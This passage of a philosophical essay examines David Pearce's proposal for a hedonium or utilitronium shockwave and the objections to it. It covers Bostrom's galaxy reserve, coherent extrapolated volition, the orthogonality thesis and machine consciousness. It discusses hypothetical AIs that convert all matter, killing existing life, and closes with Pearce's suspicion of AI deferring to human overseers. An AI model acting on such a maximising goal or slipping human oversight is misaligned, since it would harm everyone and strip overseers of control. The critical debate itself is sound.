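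Some people would still reject gradients of bliss. On the illustrative scale, the worst bereavement would feel like +70, seven times as good as the best day now. It would still be worse than any other day, but someone who thinks grief ought to hurt will feel that love itself has changed. It is hard to find a neutral mood from which to judge this. As Qualia Computing points out, people of ordinary temperament think hyperthymics are too optimistic, hyperthymics think everyone else is unreasonably pessimistic, and depressives may regard both as deluded.

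Pearce also promises continuity only for the early stages. He told Joy that this continuity is "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". In the long run he expects kinds of experience that humans cannot conceive of, and he wants "archaic humans" to be "reprogrammed or retired". Anyone who rejects utilitronium because it would erase everything familiar has some reason to worry about this future too, although the change would be more gradual.

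Pearce suspects that utilitronium repels people because it involves the loss of self. They feel that the bliss made from their matter would not be theirs, whereas someone who wakes up with a higher set-point keeps the same memories and preferences. He cannot rely much on this, because he doubts that an enduring self is a coherent idea. In his reply to Ord, he replaces selves with "here-and-nows" that natural selection has strung into sequences, and concludes that waking up merely happy after being superhappy the night before harms nobody. By the same reasoning, it would harm nobody if the next here-and-now were utilitronium. A preference utilitarian has a stronger objection, because most people do not want to be converted, whether or not they have enduring selves.

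### Pleasure without happy lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason for preferring living minds. Today only creatures with lives can feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve a life. The author thinks technology will probably make it possible to create pleasure without doing so. Repeatedly simulating the moment when someone's marriage proposal is accepted might yield more pleasure for the same computing power than simulating the whole relationship. The most efficient experience to simulate might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold.

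Friendship might be inefficient too. The author compares it to crowding in the online game *World of Warcraft*, which slows down when many players gather because it has to send each player's actions to all the others. If each of 1,000 simulated people has to represent the other 999, that requires 999,000 representations, while 1,000 solitary Robinson Crusoes need none. Even if solitude made each Crusoe less happy, the computing power saved might support enough extra Crusoes to raise total pleasure.

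A hedonistic utilitarian replied in the comments that the best experiences are probably rich ones, and that a mind's capacity for pleasure probably grows faster than the computing power it uses. If so, the best universe would contain large, interconnected minds. The claim about computing power is the same assumption that would favour Jupiter minds over specks of micro-bliss, and nobody has established it.

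The reply also leaves half of the essay's argument unanswered. Suppose the facts about computing favoured the butterfly. Anyone who would still refuse to fill the universe with butterflies thinks that something besides pleasure matters, just as someone who values economic output only when it makes people better off really values their welfare. A consistent hedonist would have to accept the butterflies. A utilitarian could say instead that pleasure counts only as part of a life, but the author notes that this needs a reason, which might be that something else about lives is valuable.

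Another commenter had learned to enter the jhanas, meditative states that can include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure was just as strong, but the commenter was bored and wanted it to stop. A hedonist can answer that boredom is unpleasant and that engineers would remove it.

If the essay is right, there is a reason to prefer varied lives even when uniform bliss is feasible and machines can maintain it safely. None of Pearce's own reasons supports that preference under those conditions. He cannot easily adopt the essay's reason, because he holds that only suffering matters ethically, and on that view a happy life has no more claim to exist than a blissful butterfly does.

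### For now, or for good?

Pearce advises even strict classical utilitarians to work for gradients for the foreseeable future, but for them this can only be a matter of timing. Nobody yet knows what utilitronium would be made of, finding out will take intelligent minds, and hardly anyone would support the project today, but all of that could change. Once the probes were ready, variation in mood would reduce total happiness. Minds spread evenly between +70 and +90 average +80, so fixing them all at +90 would add 10 units per mind. Pearce says the dips "need not be deep". If moods ranged only from +89 to +90, the gain would be half a unit per mind, but a classical utilitarian would still want it for every mind in the universe.

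Pearce suggests a compromise that he calls theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective. The shockwave would start outside the biosphere, or outside the territory of a posthuman civilisation, and fill the rest of the reachable universe. Inside that boundary, an island or archipelago of minds would live by gradients of bliss. Pearce expects little resistance from people who don't want to be converted themselves. He says they would most likely shrug if asked whether they'd mind some rock on the far side of the moon becoming utilitronium. They probably wouldn't mind losing one rock, but they might care more about losing every other galaxy. The plan also assumes that nobody else lives in the region to be converted.

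Bostrom makes a similar suggestion in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that an AI acting on it converts everything into hedonium, probably killing us all. He would prefer to set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, since a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. He accepts that this means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

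Haggstrom doubts that it is. The other galaxies will be the same either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. Setting it aside might mean 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. He suggests that excusing this by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Even so, he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

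The arithmetic supports Haggstrom. Suppose there are a billion equal galaxies, each worth *v* as utilitronium, and that a galaxy of living minds is worth a fraction *r* of that. Keeping one galaxy as a reserve for living minds loses (1 − *r*)*v*, which is at most a billionth of the total. But that could still be almost a whole galaxy of bliss, and the amount doesn't shrink as the number of other galaxies grows. A strict maximiser must refuse even this loss if it gets nothing in return.

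The maximiser would agree to the reserve if refusing it were risky enough. If seizing the last galaxy carried more than a one-in-a-billion chance of wrecking the whole project, the expected loss would exceed the gain. But the bargain would be secure only while the people in the reserve could resist.

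## What does the idea show about giving values to a superintelligence?

Writers on artificial intelligence use the shockwave to warn about the instructions we give an AI. According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" might fill the universe with hedonium. Some people would welcome that, while others find it undesirable and take this as evidence that our final values do not all reduce to happiness. Pearce has discussed the possibility in several texts since about 2010, which differ most in whether he presents it as a goal to give a machine or as a danger.

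### A goal for a moral machine

The earliest is a letter from Pearce that a LessWrong member posted with his permission, probably in 2010, as *David Pearce on Hedonic Moral Realism*. He was answering a paper by Carl Shulman and colleagues, probably *Which Consequentialism?* from 2009, about what values to give an "artificial moral agent". Pearce thought they were too pessimistic about finding an answer, and proposed that the machine maximise "the cosmic abundance of subjectively hypervaluable states". These are experiences that feel more valuable to whoever has them than anything a human has felt.

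Pearce was more worried that designers would build in human morality. Our moral instincts evolved because they helped to spread genes, and he trusts them no more than our untrained instincts about physics. He compares the ideal states of mind to perfect games of chess. The number of perfect games is finite, and a superintelligent player would have no reason to play any other kind. An impartial machine would therefore create the maximum density of ideal states within our Hubble volume. This is close to what a classical utilitarian would ask for, though Pearce says one need not be a utilitarian of that kind to want it.

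The goal is of little use to a machine that cannot measure pleasure, and Shulman and colleagues had objected that utilitarians cannot compare one person's utility with another's. Pearce replies that if volunteers who have never taken opioids are given several, they will consistently find codeine less rewarding than methadone, and methadone less rewarding than heroin. Animals can't report what they like, but they work harder for heroin than for codeine. All three drugs act on the mu-opioid receptor. Simplifying a little, he says that the intensity of bliss depends on how fully a drug activates these receptors and how many there are in the brain's hedonic hotspots. People's desires vary widely, but he thinks this mechanism is effectively the same in all vertebrates, so a good enough scanner could measure their pleasure.

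The experiment shows that people rank the drugs in the same order, but not that they get the same amount of pleasure from them. Suppose Anna gets 2, 4 and 6 units from the three drugs and Ben gets 20, 40 and 60. They rank the drugs identically, but Ben's pleasure is ten times Anna's. Counting active receptors would let us compare their pleasure only if we already knew how much each receptor produces in each brain, and it wouldn't help with utilitronium that has no receptors. Pearce also wants to separate valuable states from merely pleasurable ones, such as those produced by crack cocaine, and a scale based on how much people like heroin seems poorly suited to that.

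The readers of LessWrong were not convinced. Pearce had suggested inserting mu-opioid receptors into every neuron, and one commenter thought this was more likely to cause epilepsy than superhappiness. Another told him he had to defend either the claim that a utilitarian with this goal would not fill the universe with orgasmium or the claim that doing so would be good.

Pearce imagines a community of mathematicians who care only about beautiful equations. Engineers raise the mathematicians' mood far above its old peaks, and the mathematicians go on doing mathematics. This seems nothing like orgasmium. But a machine seeking the maximum density of felt value would replace them if a simpler mind could feel as valuable to itself using less matter.

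The LessWrong essay *Hedonium is AI Alignment* defends the second claim. It argues that an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the right goals, should pack the universe as densely as possible with positive "valence". To define valence, it asks you to number the moments of your life so that you predictably prefer to relive those with higher numbers. This ranks the moments but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Three moments could be numbered 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100, and your choices would be the same. Yet two copies of the middle moment would be worth more than one copy of the best on the first numbering (4 to 3), and far less on the second (4 to 100). An AI would need the right numbering to work out what to pack. Even if you would choose to relive a moment, much more argument is needed to show that it ought to replace everyone else.

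### Would it get there by itself?

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce asks whether a sufficiently intelligent mind might adopt this goal without being given it. He calls such a mind a "full-spectrum superintelligence", one that masters conscious experience first-hand as well as formal reasoning. He models its empathy on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else hurt. In his account, the superintelligence would have a far more powerful form of this ability and would understand your point of view better than you do.

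Pearce starts by observing that creatures with feelings mostly seek happiness, and that intelligence makes them better at getting it. By itself, this predicts only very successful egoists. Genghis Khan, Pearce notes, was not trying to spread universal bliss. But a full-spectrum superintelligence would register everybody's pains as fully as its own. Someone whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out how to derive an "ought" from an "is", and Pearce suggests that the superintelligence would respond similarly to all the suffering within its reach. It would then, "conceivably at least", launch a shockwave.

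The burning hand example supports ending suffering better than it supports creating bliss. Beings who do not exist have no point of view for the superintelligence to share, so it would feel no similar pain pushing it to create trillions of them. But it would share the point of view of everyone who did not want to be converted into utilitronium. Pearce allows that it might turn your matter into "a blissful smart angel" but says it could not wantonly hurt you. Because the angel would still be smart, this outcome is much closer to his gradients of bliss than to utilitronium.

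Part of the convergence may also come from the definition. Pearce offers spreading hypervaluable states across the cosmos as "one possible criterion" of full-spectrum superintelligence. If it is a criterion, a brilliant mind that left the galaxies alone would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence, so it could not be a counterexample to the prediction. But then we learn nothing from the prediction about how brilliant minds will behave.

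### A kind instruction and its result

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) is more wary of the shockwave. He calls it "intuitively an archetypically non-friendly outcome", although it could follow from a well-meant instruction such as "Minimise suffering, maximise happiness!" A machine that took this literally would eliminate all existing life and then any intelligence it no longer needed for spreading utilitronium, presumably including its own. Its programmers would be horrified. The essay appeared in a 2020 book, but Pearce dates it to 2012, the year of *The Biointelligence Explosion*, so the difference in tone need not mean he had changed his mind.

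Pearce does not fully endorse the horror. He writes that the correct calculation might, for now, use utilitronium only to fuel the reward pathways of living minds. He also asks whether a superintelligence would care what humans find absurd.

One proposal for avoiding such surprises is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Programmers would have the AI work out what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, rather than give it a list of values. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Pearce doubts that anyone could write this down. People would disagree about what CEV requires, so somebody would need a "meta-CEV" to reconcile them. Many of people's deepest beliefs are false or contradict one another. It is also unclear who counts as the "we" whose wishes the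 AI should work out.

His most interesting objection is that CEV might lead back to hedonium. If some version of psychological hedonism is true, and people ultimately want pleasure whatever they say, then an AI that accurately extrapolated their wishes might convert them into hedonium. He quotes a "wise junkie" who came to regret heroin and advised against it because "It's too good". Pearce adds that heroin is about as much fun as aspirin compared with hedonium, which we would never come to regret.

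That last point is weak, because hedonium can't regret anything. CEV is supposed to go by what people want before the conversion, with full knowledge of it. A person can refuse heroin precisely because they know it would make them want more.

In the letter, Pearce had made the opposite complaint, that CEV might lock in mediocrity. He asked what the extrapolated volition would be for a Neanderthal, a mouse, or a tribe born blind with no concept of sight. A commenter replied that if superhappiness is best, people who knew more would see this and CEV would choose it. The commenter added that Pearce was using his own human values to judge human values provincial.

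This reply works if people can learn what superhappiness is like without being changed by it. The blind tribe could learn all of optics and still not know what seeing is like. If superhappiness is similar, the only way to know what it is like is to feel it, and Pearce says that anyone who felt it would never want to lose it. The designers of CEV would then have to decide whether feeling it counts as information or as interference. Their decision could determine whether the extrapolated humans ask for hedonium, and CEV was meant to spare programmers such choices.

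Pearce's alternative is to raise everyone's hedonic set-point, which appeals to people with very different values. It is also a task an AI could finish, an advantage Pearce does not mention. An AI told to lift everybody's moods to between +70 and +90 on the earlier scale could do so and stop, whereas one told to maximise happiness never could. But Pearce would not want it to stop there. In 2025 he asked Joy whether he would rather be "a hedonic billionaire or a hedonic trillionaire". He concedes that if superintelligence is imminent, neither CEV nor higher set-points could realistically be ready in time.

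### Does knowing that pain is bad make an agent care?

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the accessible universe into them. Pearce told Joy that the badness of agony is an objective feature of reality, and that this "runs counter to the orthogonality thesis". That claim alone doesn't contradict the thesis, because a machine might know that agony is objectively bad and still make paperclips. Pearce needs the stronger claim that nobody can fully understand agony without being moved to prevent it.

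Pearce defended that claim against Yudkowsky in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide co-written by the forum user crazy88 (2013). Yudkowsky had grown up reading Pearce and held a similar view until 2003. He does not deny that moral statements can be true, and he agrees that a universe of happiness is better than one of paperclips. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce traces the orthogonality thesis to the belief that value judgements cannot be true or false, but Yudkowsky's version does not depend on that belief.

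Pearce's case rests on a story about a human who comes to worship paperclips through brain implants, conditioning and indoctrination. An intelligent paperclip worshipper would eventually study neuroscience and discover that paperclips seemed precious only because of signals from the brain's pleasure centres. If those connections were cut, the value would vanish. Agony is different, since its badness doesn't depend on a link to anything else. Pearce thinks that understanding this would cure the worshipper's fetish.

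It might well be, in a human. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something quite different, a machine that has an accurate model of which actions lead to which results and always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips. It would choose changes to its own code in the same way. It could predict in detail how people behave when they are in pain, because that would help it to get around them, but the prediction would never change its goal. To show that such a machine is impossible, one would have to show that a superintelligence cannot calculate how many paperclips an action will produce.

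Yudkowsky's machine has no pleasure centres. It doesn't make paperclips because they feel valuable, so it has no illusion of their value to lose. Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. A machine could likewise have this strange preference and still plan brilliantly to satisfy it, and that ability to plan is what makes a superintelligence dangerous. This is true even though most people would call the man irrational, and perhaps a perfectly rational agent would share neither his indifference nor a passion for paperclips.

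Pearce separates liking, which he associates with opioids, from wanting, which he associates with dopamine. He told Yudkowsky that a brain with its dopamine system knocked out could feel pure bliss without any desire. His own distinction makes his argument harder to defend, because if bliss need not motivate the mind that feels it, it is hard to see why knowing about bliss should motivate a different mind to spread it. Pain seems to support his argument better, since wanting it to stop seems to be part of what pain is. But another commenter asked whether a mind has to feel a cow's distress to know all about it, or could represent the distress accurately in some other way.

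The conviction that pleasure is good and pain is bad is unusually strong, and Pearce treats it as direct knowledge of the world's "inbuilt metric". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares much of this conviction but questions where it comes from. Its strength alone does not show that it avoids the problems facing other claims to know objective moral facts, because a creature that evolved to avoid injury would presumably be just as certain of it whether or not it were true.

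In the 2013 exchange, Pearce eventually suggested treating minds with a pleasure-pain axis separately from hypothetical paperclippers. That was sensible, but it concedes most of what Yudkowsky wanted. Pearce thinks that digital computers feel nothing, so on his view the machines that companies are building belong with the paperclippers. As he told Joy in 2025, such a machine could produce dolorium as blindly as hedonium. His letter had drawn a hopeful conclusion from almost the same premise. It said that an AI with no grasp of other minds could still realise the best possible universe, because scientists could identify the physical basis of value and specify it in advance. That would depend on the scientists getting the specification right, since the machine would have no way to detect a mistake in it.

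Pearce does not expect a machine takeover. "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong," he told Joy, referring to Yudkowsky's forecast of near-certain extinction. If the forecast were right, Pearce said, machine superintelligence would "elegantly align" with traditional negative utilitarianism, since a universe of paperclips contains no suffering.

### Why would a computer feel nothing?

His confidence rests on the binding problem, the question of how separate processes in a brain combine into one experience. Pearce thinks experience is the inner nature of all physical things, so he needs to explain how tiny pieces of it combine. More than a billion people holding hands do not become a single mind, and he asks why 86 billion neurons should. He then imagines replacing the 1s and 0s in a computer with tiny pixels of experience and running the same program. The program would work as before, and the pixels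 would stay separate however fast or complex it was. Pearce concludes that a computer has no unified mind and therefore cannot feel pleasure or pain.

Pearce proposes that brains escape this because quantum superposition joins the activity of many neurons into one physical state. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such states break down within a trillionth of a second in the warm brain, which most people take as a reason to dismiss the idea. Pearce accepts that the states are very brief and suggests that experience is a rapid succession of them, like the frames of a film. He acknowledges that this is a minority view and says future interferometry experiments could test it.

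Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so a computer with the same organisation as a brain would have the same mind. On this view, the way the parts use one another's information unifies an experience, and swapping the material of the parts proves nothing. Pearce replies that functionalists can't say both that a program is identical with a conscious state and that it generates one, but they can stop saying "generates". They would still have to explain why any processing feels like something. Pearce has a similar problem, since it isn't obvious why a single quantum state should be a single mind.

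If the functionalists are right, some future AI might feel pain. To care about our pain, it would also need something like mirror-touch synaesthesia, and its designers might have no reason to build that in.

### Can hedonium be happy about nothing?

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, questions whether copying a happy state would produce happiness. He compares Napoleon in battle with a brain that forms by chance in space and has the same thoughts for a day. Napoleon's thoughts refer to real soldiers. Armstrong accepts that the thoughts of a Napoleon in a detailed simulation also refer to something, namely simulated soldiers. The chance brain's symbols refer to nothing, and he calls the process "literally insane".

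Hedonium may be in the same position. Suppose that part of what makes someone happy is knowing that they could go out and explore. An AI records this state and fills the universe with copies, which leaves nowhere to explore because every place contains another copy. Replacing "could explore" with "couldn't explore" throughout the program wouldn't change how it runs. Armstrong concludes that real happiness needs a mind in contact with a fairly rich environment, which would make hedonium far bulkier than its supporters imagine. By the same standard, a detailed simulation of people in terrible situations could contain real suffering, a danger he calls "mind crime".

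The objection is strongest against hedonium made from happy thoughts, such as the endlessly repeated marriage proposal discussed earlier. It is weaker against Pearce's version, because he thinks pure bliss is not about anything and so has no symbols that could fail to refer. A commenter also pointed out that wireheaded humans would presumably feel real pleasure even if very little happened in their lives. The argument should also apply to pain. If a trillion copies of joy are empty because there is nothing to be joyful about, a trillion copies of despair should be empty for the same reason. Yet people with severe depression often despair about nothing in particular, and nobody doubts that they suffer. Armstrong may have shown that copied happiness would have little value, but it is less clear that it would not be felt.

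### From a written goal to trained principles

In all of these arguments, programmers write a goal into a "seed AI", a first machine that then improves itself, so everything depends on wording the goal correctly. The online version of *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, which Pearce last updated in 2026, still describes the problem this way.

Developers now train models on long written statements of principle that give weight to human oversight. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explains to its models why they should act in certain ways. When the models' aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants them to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) starts from faithfulness to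 human intent, within firm limits and subject to human oversight.

A model that followed either document would not launch a shockwave on its own initiative, even if it found no mistake in Pearce's derivation. This safeguard does not require anyone to refute classical utilitarianism or find a better quantity to maximise. But it depends on the training working, and a model may not follow a written principle under pressure.

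Pearce would probably object to having humans as the overseers. He suspects that "human-friendly Superintelligence" may one day sound like "cannibal-friendly Superintelligence", and points out that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who cannot yet talk. An AI that defers to humans would defer to the people who run the factory farms, even if it came to agree with Pearce that the farms should close.
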